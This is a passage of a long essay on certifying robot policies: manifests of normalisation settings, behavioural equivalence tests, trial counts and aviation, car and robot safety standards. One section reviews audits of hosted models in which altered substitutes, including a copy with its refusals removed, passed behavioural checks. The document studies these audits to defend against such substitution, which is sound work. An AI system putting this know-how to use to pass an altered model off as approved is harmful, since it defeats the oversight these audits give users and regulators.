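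An arm that replays a recording does not respond to new camera images. If the wrong key leaves the gripper a centimetre to the left of the bowl, the arm continues the recording and the gripper closes on air. A working model would receive a new image showing the gripper in the wrong place and might steer it back. Replay could therefore make a wrong key look more damaging than it would be on a working robot. It could also make the key look less damaging, because a working model may perform worse and worse once the gripper is in a position that didn't occur in training.

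A working model can fail because of the image preparation, the wording of the instruction, an unlucky random choice or its own mistake. Tai chose replay to rule out these causes. If a replayed movement succeeds with one key and fails with another, changing the key was enough to cause the failure. He doesn't claim to have measured how often real robots would fail.

In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point from real robots. They trained π0.5 on five tasks one after another, using a pair of six-jointed arms, for each of four task sequences. They scored each task from 0 to 100 over ten trials on the real arms, with partial credit for completed steps. The final models averaged 62.0 when each task kept its own normalisation statistics in training and testing. When the researchers kept the training the same but tested every task with the first task's statistics,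 the average fell to 25.9.

When the researchers used the first task's statistics for both training and testing, the average was 77.0, higher than with each task's own statistics. The drop in performance came from pairing weights with statistics they had not trained on. Neither the weights nor the statistics were faulty alone, which is good support for Tai's view that an auditor should approve the two together.

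The damage also depended on which wrong statistics the model was given. In one single-arm sequence, which began with stacking bowls, the mismatch lowered the average from 74.2 to 51.3. In another, which had the same five tasks but began with pressing a button, the mismatch lowered the average from 78.5 to 22.0. These averages understate the effect somewhat, because the first task in each sequence still had its own statistics.

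However, the statistics that Hong and colleagues swapped scale both the model's outputs and one of its inputs, the robot's readings of its own joints. The swap therefore distorted those readings and caused the outputs to be converted wrongly, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The results show that a statistics mismatch does serious harm when a model can see and react, but they do not show that the unnormaliser causes all of that harm.

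### Small displacements

Tai's results don't give auditors a threshold below which a displacement needs no further attention. He grouped the Goal replays by displacement and found that 28.6 per cent failed below 0.05, 48.5 per cent between 0.05 and 0.10, 73.2 per cent between 0.10 and 0.15, and more than 90 per cent above that.

None of these groups seems to include replays with the intended key. Together they hold 336 replays, which is exactly 28 demonstrations times three wrong keys times four degrees of blending. The 70 replays below 0.05 probably come mostly from blends that were only a quarter of the way to a wrong key.

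Small errors do so much damage partly because an arm replaying recorded motions never corrects itself. A working model might tolerate these errors better, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

Displacement also ranks keys poorly. On Goal, MIXED-ALL moved the actions less than SPATIAL-V2 did but caused more failures. At a displacement of about 0.15, there were 8 successes out of 28 on Goal and none on Object. Displacement and failure were only loosely correlated across the Goal replays (0.47). Tai accepts this and concludes that a large displacement is strong evidence that the robot is not running the intended policy, while a small one meets only one necessary condition and does not show that the robot is safe.

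### Whether an ordinary acceptance test would do

A sceptic could accept all this and still question whether the formula is useful, because the people who install an arm will notice if it fails every trial. They will run it a few dozen times, see it miss the bowl, and look for the mistake.

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) gives the sceptic some support. It describes a robot policy that was compressed from 12 layers to 8 and still matched the original on 600 recorded trajectories. When the smaller policy controlled the robot in a simulated pick-and-place task, it delivered the object to its target in none of 24 trials, although it moved the object in 18. Every check on recorded data had missed this failure. The fault differs from a wrong key because compression had changed the weights, but ExecSpec also works from recorded data, so it too could miss failures that appear only when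 the model is in control.

Acceptance tests are much less likely to catch partial failures. With the statistics moved a quarter of the way to SPATIAL-V2, 22 of Tai's 28 Goal replays succeeded (79 per cent). An arm with that success rate would pass a test requiring at least eight successes in ten trials about 63 per cent of the time. Although nobody would install such a blend by accident, two datasets recorded on similar tasks could easily have statistics that differ by as little.

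An acceptance test also has to move the arm, which may move too far. Tai therefore recommends blocking a mismatch before anyone runs the robot or even a simulation. Comparing two short lists of numbers takes seconds and identifies the fault, whereas a failed trial only shows that there is one. It is sensible to do both, starting with the comparison.

### "Only a configuration bug"

Tai argues that if a setting changes the robot's physical actions, it helps determine which policy the robot has, so changing it produces a different policy. Engineers may feel that this is a grand description of a familiar problem, a mistyped key that somebody should correct. Tai answers that people who call this a configuration bug have in mind a fixed policy from which the robot has accidentally departed. He adds that an auditor can detect the change and calculate its size before anything fails.

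The second point does little to answer the objection, because engineers catch many ordinary bugs before anything fails. ExecSpec requires the user to specify the intended key, and a departure from what someone intended is roughly what people mean by a bug. Both sides would tell the integrator to fix a wrong key before running the arm.

They would disagree about whether the arm is approved in the meantime. If the arm is a faulty copy of an approved model, the approval seems to hold until somebody discovers the fault. If it is a different policy, the approval never covered it, and the integrator has to show that it matches the approved policy before claiming approval. Tai's arrangement is safer for this error, which leaves the tokens, the normalised actions and the checkpoint hash correct. A defender of the weights view can get the same protection by requiring a match with the reference settings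 as a condition of approval, but that makes the settings part of what is approved.

The word "bug" doesn't apply to settings with no correct value, such as the execution horizon. Under Tai's definition, changing the horizon from 16 actions to 8 creates a new policy, because chunk execution is one of the controller conventions. The drawback is that every sensible adjustment creates a new policy, whether or not it affects safety.

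### What the manifest should list

Tai proposes a manifest that records settings as well as files. He lists nine fields as a minimum, and five more for models that produce tokens or action chunks.

| Field | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint hash | Which weights the robot loads |
| Metadata key | Which dataset's statistics the unnormaliser uses |
| Hash of the statistics | Whether the numbers behind the key have changed |
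| Normalisation mask | Which dimensions the unnormaliser converts |
| Number of action dimensions | How many numbers the controller expects |
| Gripper convention | Whether a high value opens or closes the fingers |
| Absolute or relative actions | Whether a command is a position or a change of position |
| Control frequency | How many commands the arm receives per second |
| Action hold duration | How long each command stays in force |
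| Chunk-execution convention | How the arm works through a sequence of predicted actions |
| Image preprocessing | How the software resizes and crops the picture |
| Camera orientation | Which way up the picture is |
| Proprioceptive fields | Which readings of its own body the robot passes to the model |
| Token decoding convention | How tokens become normalised actions |

The manifest needs the hash of the statistics as well as the key, because two files can use the same key for different numbers. This happens when someone recomputes the statistics after adding demonstrations and keeps the old name, and the key alone would not show the change. The split between the nine and the five is less convincing, since a model that produces neither tokens nor chunks still depends on how the software crops its images.

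*Physical AI* takes a similar position when discussing maintenance. It treats the weights, action decoder, normalisation statistics, robot-specific adapters and runtime configuration as one deployment version. A team that returns to last month's weights after a bad update, but keeps this month's statistics, has not restored last month's version. A team in a hurry could easily do this, and an auditor who looked only at the checkpoint hash would conclude that the old, approved model was back in service.

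*Physical AI* also asks teams to record items missing from Tai's list, including the numerical precision, the computing device and whatever else is running on it. Library versions should be recorded too. OpenVLA's code won't start unless the installed version of one image library is among four tested versions, and it warns that untested versions of two other libraries may make the model perform worse. Two robots' manifests could therefore match on all fourteen of Tai's fields and still miss a difference that OpenVLA's developers thought worth a warning.

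Another way to deal with conventions is to reduce their number. *XPolicyLab* (2026) sets out a standard format for what robots observe and do, with a fixed order for the numbers that describe a pose. Its serving code decodes every image in the same way, so a model cannot silently receive colours in an order that wasn't used in training. If everyone adopted such a format, several lines of the manifest would become unnecessary. The manifest would still need to cover normalisation, because *XPolicyLab* leaves that step to an adapter written for each model, and an adapter can load the wrong statistics.

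A manifest is also only a claim about a robot, and someone still has to check that the robot matches it.

### Exact equality and rounding

Tai's definition requires exactly equal probabilities after every history. Computers round their arithmetic, and a new graphics card may round differently, which can change the last digits of an action. Even the same machine may not give identical results twice. Read literally, the definition would make hardly any two working arms equivalent, so an auditor could almost never extend a finding from one to another.

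Tai does not offer a tolerance, and he warns that the 0.20 threshold in his results is a scale for reporting, not a safety margin. In practice he relies instead on the manifest, with the rule that two deployments are different policies if they differ in a setting that affects what reaches the controller. An auditor can apply that rule without measuring any probabilities. The definition still helps the auditor decide which settings to list, since it covers any setting that could change a physical action if changed alone. The graphics card meets that test, so the auditor still has to decide how small a change must be before it can be ignored.

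If the definition includes a tolerance, each of twelve monthly updates might change the arm's actions by less than that tolerance, while the twelve together change them by far more. An auditor can detect this cumulative change by comparing every version with the tested version instead of the previous one.

The size of the tolerance is harder to settle. Tai says it would have to stay within the distance between a good action and the nearest action that ruins the task. That distance changes from moment to moment. An error of a centimetre may do no harm while the hand crosses open space towards the bowl, but may knock the bowl over as the fingers close on the rim. The distance depends on the bowl and the table as much as on anything in the manifest, and Tai does not assume that anyone can measure it on a deployed robot.

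## The case for identifying the model by its behaviour

An auditor can also compare two robots' behaviour instead of their files. On this view, two deployments run the same model if tests find no difference between them larger than a tolerance the auditor fixed in advance, regardless of their hashes and manifests. Tai's executable equivalence also concerns behaviour, but no amount of testing can establish it.

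The auditor has to choose which conditions to test, how to measure a difference, and how large a difference to accept. If d(A, B) is the difference between deployments A and B on the chosen conditions, they count as the same model when

d(A, B) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance.

Identifying the model by its behaviour suits people outside the developer's company, since a buyer can run an arm without seeing its weights or serving code. Tests can also pick up the effects of settings that nobody thought to list. If a new version of an image library makes the arm miss the bowl, the arm will miss it in a test too. Harmless changes, such as saving the weights in another file format, don't count as a change of model.

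Researchers have developed the methods furthest on hosted language models, because customers can send prompts and read answers but usually can't inspect the servers.

### Two-sample tests

Several companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and a customer may wonder whether a company serves the model Meta released. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the service, then tests whether both sets could have come from one distribution.

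Their preferred test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. Apart from a scaling factor, the difference between the trusted copy and the service is

(average matches between two trusted answers) + (average matches between two service answers) − 2 × (average matches between a trusted and a service answer)

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but a trusted answer and a service answer match at only 10. The difference is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To check whether this could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the difference each time. If the original difference exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the customer concludes that the service differs.

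With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, 77.4 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 commercial Llama services in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each, and it flagged 11. Some of those differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different language model would have.

The result depends on what the test counts as a match. Gao and colleagues point out that a test that only records whether each answer passes an automatic check can't distinguish two models with the same accuracy, however differently they write. Task success on a robot is an equally coarse measure.

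*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's computation, describes another test. The test takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely.

These methods can miss small alterations. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to separate the outputs of four models from those of their quantised copies, and every classifier was right about half the time, no better than guessing. They also tried the test that Gao and colleagues prefer, which detected 8-bit quantisation in smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues had found it good at detecting 8-bit copies, so its sensitivity seems to vary a good deal from model to model.

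These tests also assume that the two deployments are the same until the evidence is strong enough to reject that, so a customer who collects very little evidence will nearly always find "no difference". An auditor who wants to extend an approval to a second robot has to start by assuming that the robots differ by more than δ, and collect enough evidence to reject that.

### Behavioural fingerprints

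A fingerprint is a pattern of behaviour that lets an auditor recognise a model. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built fingerprints for coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run software through a harness. They gave each agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one pair, the first test run works normally in one version and returns a temporary error in the other. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the agent retried, looked for a cause or changed the code, and turned the agent's six runs into 272 numbers.

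The method identified the right model 91 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the harness, when the model was one of 24 with fingerprints on file. It did less well when the test included models that were not on file. It then correctly recognised 71 to 76 per cent of the samples from known models, and wrongly matched 12 to 15 per cent of the samples from unknown models to a known one.

A fingerprint identifies the nearest known model, which is not enough for an approval, because an altered copy of an approved model will usually be nearest to the original. Wang and colleagues say their evidence does not establish that two models share weights. They also had to collect separate fingerprints for each harness, which is a problem for anyone hoping to recognise a model by its behaviour alone.

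### Honest services that fail the test

The provider of a coding agent may switch the model's reasoning off, add its own instructions or use an official lower-precision version, all without deceiving anyone. An audit that compares the service with only one reference configuration can therefore lead to a false accusation. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CertClaim* by running an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows. When they compared each service with the default configuration only, they wrongly accused the provider in 68.6 per cent of audits. The rate fell to 1.4 per cent when they compared each service with all nine.

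Across six settings with open models, quadrupling the amount of testing raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7 to 37.0 per cent. This is because a larger sample detects real differences more reliably, and a service does behave differently with its reasoning switched off.

Widening the tolerance to accept every permitted configuration can also admit altered models. When Lu and colleagues chose the smallest tolerance that let all nine configurations pass, three altered versions of the model also passed: a 4-bit copy, a version with an edit meant to preserve behaviour, and one without the original's tendency to refuse harmful requests. All three behaved more like the default than some of the permitted configurations did.

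CertClaim, the method Lu and colleagues propose, makes the permitted configurations part of the provider's claim. The auditor first records how the genuine model behaves in each configuration, then rejects the claim only if the evidence rules out all of them. For the claim to stand, a single configuration has to explain all the evidence. Otherwise, a substitute could pass by matching one configuration in how it works through a task and another in its wording. When Lu and colleagues dropped this requirement, detection of the 4-bit copy running in a permitted configuration fell from 100 to 66.7 per cent.

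CertClaim detected an average of 97 per cent of substitutes across 18 combinations of model, harness and task suite, with the false-accusation rate held at 1 per cent. It was weakest on models made by blending the genuine weights with those of a closely related model. Lu and colleagues also call it valid in all 18 settings, but their standard allows for sampling error, and the measured false-accusation rate reached 7.1 per cent in one setting.

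Whether those accusations were false depends on how the model is defined. Lu and colleagues count a service with reasoning off as the same model because it has the same weights. On a strict behavioural view, the test was right and the service runs a different model. CertClaim is therefore a compromise, in which somebody lists the permitted settings and tests are used to check whether a service matches one of them. The same approach could work for robots. An auditor could test an arm at execution horizons of 8 and 16 actions, approve both, and later check whether another arm behaves as the first did at either setting.

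### Serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows how long a change in behaviour can go unexplained even when the company runs its own tests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that serve its Claude models:

- From 5 August, routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs.
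- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- In the same week, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. By then, its ordinary evaluations had missed the routing fault for about three weeks. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September, after the fault had lasted 30 days. Willison (2025) quotes a status notice that gives the same dates. Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

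At first the routing fault affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. An auditor who sent 250 requests, as in the test by Gao and colleagues, would have expected about two to be misrouted, with a 13 per cent chance that none were. The chance of none would have been even higher in practice because the routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the right server tended to stay there. The share of requests affected rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

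The compiler bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on, so an auditor who turned on extra logging might have made it disappear.

This episode partly supports identifying the model by its behaviour. Anthropic traces all three faults to its infrastructure, so comparing hashes of the weights would probably have found nothing, and nobody can list an unknown compiler bug in a manifest. Users doing ordinary work noticed that the answers had got worse, although the scheduled tests had passed. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and says it will run them continuously on the systems its customers use. This is sensible, because a test before release could not have caught a fault that began afterwards.

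### One robot policy compared with itself

Behavioural comparison is harder with robots because the same policy can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) edited the weights of a π0.5 policy and tested each edit against the original in simulation. To see how much results vary without an edit, they also compared the original with itself, using the same random seeds so that each pair of trials should have started alike.

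In an earlier study by the same researchers, the unchanged policy succeeded at a stacking task in 26 of 64 trials, then in 23 of 64 when rerun. Although the totals were close, 37 of the 64 trials changed result, with 20 going from success to failure and 17 from failure to success. Two unrelated sets of trials with the same success rates would differ on about 30, so matching the seeds does not seem to have made the results any more repeatable. In another rerun, the policy succeeded in 35 of 64 trials.

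On a second task, placing a box of butter on a box of raisins, the unchanged policy went from 14 successes in 16 trials to 8. All six changes were from success to failure. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of six in the same direction would be

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.031

At the usual 5 per cent threshold, an auditor would have concluded that the policy differed from itself. This error can occur in up to one in twenty such tests, so a single case proves little, but it is a good reason to compare the original with itself before attributing a difference in behaviour to a new version.

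The cause of the variation is unknown. In the earlier study, paired trials already differed in their first camera image, and Abbas and Seraj suggest that the graphics hardware may not compute the simulation identically each time. An auditor should expect at least some variation of this kind on a real workbench, which has no seed to set.

Abbas and Seraj calculate the smallest change that a paired comparison can reliably detect as

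2.8 × √(q / n)

where n is the number of pairs and q is the share of pairs that disagree. With q at 30 per cent, 64 pairs can detect a change of about 19 percentage points and 256 pairs a change of about 10. Many updates that matter would have smaller effects than that.

### How many trials an auditor needs

Suppose an approved arm succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the auditor wants to show that an updated arm has lost less than 2 percentage points. The auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing an arm that has lost exactly 2 points, and wants an 80 per cent chance of passing one that has lost nothing. For independent trials, the usual approximation for the number needed on each deployment is

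n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5 and 80 per cent. The tolerance is squared, so halving it requires four times as many trials.

Rare harms need a different calculation. If a harm occurs with probability r in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that r is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs

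(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives an n of about 30,000, without a single harmful event. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

| What the auditor wants to show | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Loss of success below 5 points | 235 on each deployment |
| Loss of success below 2 points | 1,470 on each deployment |
| Loss of success below 1 point | 5,900 on each deployment |
| Harm rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 without an event |
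| Harm rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 without an event |

At a minute per trial, 1,470 trials take about 25 hours, which a manufacturer could manage for an important update. Running 30,000 trials takes about three weeks, day and night. Each configuration needs its own 30,000 unless the auditor has another reason to think two are equally safe, so an arm with nine permitted configurations, like the Qwen service, would need 270,000. Choi and colleagues ran each model 2,000 times in simulation. That many runs could at best show that a harm occurs in fewer than about 1 run in 670, and the researchers did not record harms.

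### What the tests leave out

Even 30,000 trials without a failure only support conclusions about conditions like the ones tested. If every trial took place in daylight with nobody near the bench, the auditor has learned little about how the arm behaves at dusk with a child reaching across it.

One model in the CertClaim experiments had been altered to remove refusals, the behaviour that a safety auditor would care about most. It still stayed within the tolerance on coding tasks, because those tasks rarely give a model anything to refuse.

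Changing a model's behaviour in one area sometimes changes it in another. When Gao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. An auditor may therefore learn from ordinary tasks that a model has changed, but would need other evidence to find out whether the change is dangerous.

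The tolerance is a harder problem for this view because it decides what counts as the same model, and test results can't determine what it should be. A loss of 2 points that takes the failure rate from 5 to 7 per cent means 40 per cent more failures. That may be acceptable if the arm sets the bowl down short of the plate, but not if it sometimes closes on a hand. Even within a harm limit of 1 in 10,000 tasks, a fleet of 1,000 arms that each do 100 tasks a day could injure ten people daily. Whoever chooses δ is therefore making a safety judgement and should have to justify it on safety grounds.

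### Comparing commands as well as outcomes

Defenders of the behavioural view can reply that success rates are a poor measure of behaviour. An auditor can instead test at the action interface, where the software sends physical commands to the controller. The auditor gives both deployments the same recorded images, instructions and joint readings, fixes the random numbers the model uses, and compares the resulting commands. The auditor would detect a wrong metadata key on the first recording where the two conversions disagree.

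Two policies can succeed equally often and still behave differently. Abbas and Seraj changed a single weight in a robot policy, which made the gripper more likely to close. On the same recorded inputs, the original policy commanded a closed gripper 674 times out of 1,440, and the edited policy did so 781 times. In simulated trials across seven tasks, each policy succeeded in 117 of 240. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would have called them the same model and missed a difference that could matter when a person's fingers are near the gripper.

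Comparing commands also helps with rare conditions. To test what happens when a child reaches across the bench, the auditor can record a dummy hand there once and replay the recording to every new version. Comparing commands also avoids most of the variation between reruns, since no simulated or real objects move. The tolerance becomes easier to discuss, because engineers can argue more usefully about a centimetre of unexpected movement near a hand than about a 2-point difference in success rate.

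Comparing commands on recorded data cannot replace trials. The compressed policy in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* passed every check on recorded data and failed only when it controlled the robot. Recordings may not contain the situations that a policy's own errors lead it into. An auditor therefore needs both, and comparing commands requires access to the arm's software at the point where it sends them. A buyer who can only watch the arm work still has to rely on outcomes.

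## The case for certifying the whole system

A robot arm that moves 2.5 cm when it should move 0.5 cm can crush the finger of a worker beside it, but hurts nobody if it is inside a locked cage. The weights, settings and commands are the same in both cases, so an auditor who knows only those cannot tell how dangerous the arm is. The danger also depends on what the gripper holds, because a movement that is harmless with a sponge may injure someone with a knife.

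Safety engineers in older industries therefore approve more than a policy. They argue that machines hurt people in particular places, so an assessor should approve an identified build of the whole system, for stated conditions of use, under a controlled process. A build is one exact combination of hardware, software and settings. The conditions cover what work the machine does, where it does it and who may be nearby. The process specifies who may change the build, what they must check first and what they must record.

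The first flight of Ariane 5, in June 1996, shows why the whole system should be certified. Its engineers had reused navigation software that worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, a number grew too large for the space the software reserved for it, and both navigation computers failed. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The inquiry board found that the software's requirements had left out Ariane 5's trajectory. Comparing hashes would not have prevented the accident, because the engineers intended to use the same software.

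### Aircraft software and its data

Aviation already has names for these parts. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software since 2011, separates executable object code from parameter data items. Executable object code is the compiled instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. Parameter data items are data sets that change what the software does without changing those instructions. A file describing a particular engine is a typical example. Engineers identify and track each data item separately from the code. The standard's previous edition had no provisions for parameter data, according to AFuzion's *PDI’s*, a guide for developers. The US regulator, the FAA, recognises DO-178C in its circular on airborne software.

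Normalisation statistics and the metadata key fit this description almost exactly. Under DO-178C, an applicant must show that each value in a parameter file is correct and consistent with the others, and that verification has covered every element of the file. RTCA (2024), which publishes the standard, explains that the coverage objective exists because these files can be large and complex, and compares it to the objectives for testing the structure of the code.

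An engineer could check OpenVLA's statistics for one dataset in an afternoon, because seven dimensions with two percentiles each make fourteen numbers. If the file held statistics for ten datasets, the engineer would have to check all ten or remove the nine that the arm doesn't need.

The weights are also data that change behaviour without changing the code, but the same rule achieves very little for them. One prediction uses nearly all of OpenVLA's seven billion weights, so running the model on a single camera image would "cover" the file but reveal almost nothing about it. No one can say what the correct value of a given weight is, either.

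Aircraft manufacturers also sometimes complete a parameter file only after certification, while they build or maintain the aircraft, which leaves it unclear who should check that the file is correct, and when. An auditor faces the same question when an integrator picks a metadata key on site.

### The trained model and the inference model

Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, aimed to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves for neural networks. They worked at Xwing, a company developing automated flight, and their example was a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. DO-178C relies on tracing each line of code to a requirement, which doesn't work when the behaviour comes from millions of trained numbers. The team therefore proposed tracking the data, code, starting weights and random seeds behind each model, and judging its performance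 on images not used in training.

Gariel and colleagues also specified which model the performance figures describe. If engineers prune or quantise a network after training, the network that flies differs from the one they trained. The applicant would then have to measure performance on the model used in flight or show that the difference between the two stays within acceptable bounds. If the test and flight environments differ, the applicant must also check that the program behaves the same in both.

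This was an early proposal with a small demonstration (724 training images and 379 test images), and the researchers did not intend to certify the model they trained. The proposal assumes a network that always gives the same output for the same input and keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Many VLA models choose their actions partly at random, so the proposal would not cover them.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes the same distinction in a March 2024 concept paper. It separates the trained model from the inference model, which engineers produce by adapting the trained model to the computer that will run it. They may remove parts that only training needs, change the file format, or use different arithmetic. EASA expects the applicant to set a tolerance for how far the two models' outputs may differ and to check every step of the adaptation against it. An optimisation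 that changes the model's behaviour goes back to the learning process for verification.

The applicant must then test the inference model, including its response to sensor noise and to conditions such as snow or fog. If the applicant does all the verification on the target computer, EASA drops its requirement to analyse how that computer differs from the one used in training. This is sensible, because the results then come from the computer that will run the model and do not depend on its similarity to the training computer.

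The inference model is still narrower than Tai's executable policy, because it may exclude the unnormaliser and the gripper convention. SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard that uses a broader unit. Their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), calls this unit the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, treated as a single entity for assurance. On a robot arm, that would seem to include the image crop and the unnormaliser, while the motor controller would remain conventional equipment under existing standards.

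The presentation also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither, although a qualified model may have recorded problems that are still open. On that reading, an arm with the wrong metadata key is not approved while it waits for a fix, which is close to Tai's position.

The standard is late. Its first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, and it excludes functions whose failure would have the most serious consequences. A policy trained on human demonstrations might count as learning from labelled examples, but one improved by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial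 and reward, would not. EASA (2026) released a revised concept paper for comment in June that does address reinforcement learning, but it is guidance in preparation for rules and is not yet final.

### Road vehicles

Cars receive software updates for years after approval, so regulators had to decide early how to keep track of what they had approved. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, defines software as both digital data and instructions, and counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update. An equivalent rule for robots would cover weights, normalisation statistics and metadata keys without naming them.

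The regulation uses an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. The R79SWIN, for instance, identifies the software relevant to a car's approval under Regulation No. 79, which covers steering. The manufacturer defines the identifier and must change it when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. Either a technician can read the identifier through the car's standard diagnostic port, or the manufacturer declares the software versions instead.

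An RXSWIN therefore identifies software less precisely than a hash does. Two cars can have the same RXSWIN but run different steering software, provided the difference did not affect the approval. The manufacturer keeps a register that lists, for each RXSWIN, the software versions and the checksums or similar data that confirm them. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and certifies it for at most three years at a time.

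Applied to robots, this arrangement would let a factory see one short approval number on each arm, while the register held the full manifest, including the checkpoint hash. If an auditor found a defect that came from training, the register would show which arms ran those weights. Whole-system approval would therefore keep the main practical advantage of identifying a model by its weights. But the number is reliable only if the manufacturer correctly judges which changes matter, and a manufacturer has a commercial reason to decide that few do.

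ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, divides settings into configuration data, which control how engineers build the software, and calibration data, which supply values to the software after the build. An engine's idle speed is calibration data. So is a setting that adapts one program to left-hand or right-hand drive, which is much like a metadata key that adapts one checkpoint to a particular dataset. Engineers have to specify and verify safety-related calibration data, and protect them against unintended changes with measures such as plausibility checks and error-detecting codes. Plausibility checks matter more here, because error-detecting codes catch corrupted files but miss a valid file for the wrong robot.

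None of this shows that a self-driving car is safe, because that requires an argument about the whole vehicle. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for the developer to write that argument as a safety case. It starts with the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. For a robot arm, one claim might be that it never moves fast enough to injure someone at the next bench. The evidence could include the controller's speed limit, tests of that limit, and a record of which controller version the arm runs.

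UL 4600 requires the developer to justify its evidence in a safety case, have an independent assessor examine the case, and revise it when experience on the road contradicts it. The standard does not set a number of test miles or a passing score. The UN rules drafted for automated driving systems are similar, with a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use. A developer can write a persuasive case around weak evidence, so this approach depends on the assessor to catch the problem.

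### Robots

Robot standards already treat safety as a property of the whole application. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for the industrial robot as its maker supplies it and another for the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece, the surrounding machines and the space where people may stand. An arm on its own has no task, so the integrator has to assess the risks once the arm is given one.

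Protection comes mainly from safety functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and force limits. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, treats the adjustable parameters of these functions as part of the safety design and requires them to be protected against unauthorised changes. The Danish manufacturer Universal Robots shows a checksum of the safety configuration on its arms' control screens, so a technician can see whether somebody has altered a limit. The checksum does not cover the program that decides where the arm goes or the weights of a learned model.

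ISO 10218 sets no requirements for how a developer trains, tests or identifies a learned policy. An engineer could defend the omission by arguing that if the safety functions hold whatever the task program commands, it doesn't matter whether a person wrote that program or training produced it. This argument works well for an arm that stops when somebody opens the cage door, but badly for the arm that drops a pan of hot oil, because releasing the gripper breaks no limit on speed or force.

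Treating the learned part as an untrusted program behind a reliable stop also assumes that stopping is safe. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. ISO 25785-1, a standard in preparation, concerns industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, so it would apply whether engineers wrote the balancing controller by hand or trained it. If they trained it, the auditor can no longer treat the learned part as untrusted, because the robot may need it to stop safely.

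### Updates, bought-in weights and new sites

Approving the whole system takes a lot of testing when the system keeps changing. Suppose a company has robot arms at 200 sites and updates their weights every month. If each combination of site and weights is a separate build, the company has 2,400 builds a year to approve. It could not run 30,000 trials on each of them, or even 300. Either the company would probably stop fixing known faults, because every fix would need a new approval, or assessors would begin to approve builds without examining them.

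The weights may also come from another company, which does not have to share its training data or records. EASA's concept paper allows an applicant to use a third-party model and rely on the supplier's documentation for several training objectives. If the documentation is insufficient, the applicant has to meet those objectives directly, which may be impossible if it has only downloaded a checkpoint. The π0.5 base model, for example, came without even its normalisation statistics.

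EASA also wants the applicant to identify and deactivate any functions of a bought-in model that the product does not use. A VLA model accepts any written instruction, so its unused functions are hard to list. An integrator could restrict the arm to a fixed list of instructions, but the model could still respond to one of those instructions, such as "put the bowl on the plate", with a movement it learned for some other task.

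Evidence from one robot may not apply to the next, either. If, as this view holds, danger depends on the bench, the gripper and the people nearby, a result from one bench cannot settle whether a robot is safe at another. A strict assessor would start again at every site, so certifying one arm would not allow a manufacturer to sell a thousand as certified.

### Dividing the evidence

Safety engineers reply that approving a whole system doesn't require retesting all of it each time. They divide the evidence among the parts and state what each part assumes about the others. ISO 26262 calls a component developed this way a "safety element out of context". Its supplier doesn't know which car will use it, so they write down assumptions about the car and show that the component is safe if those assumptions hold. The carmaker then has to show that its car meets them.

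Some evidence about a robot does not depend on the weights at all. Suppose a scanner stops an arm when a person comes too close. The distance at which it must react is at least

distance = (person's speed + arm's top speed) × (reaction time + stopping time)

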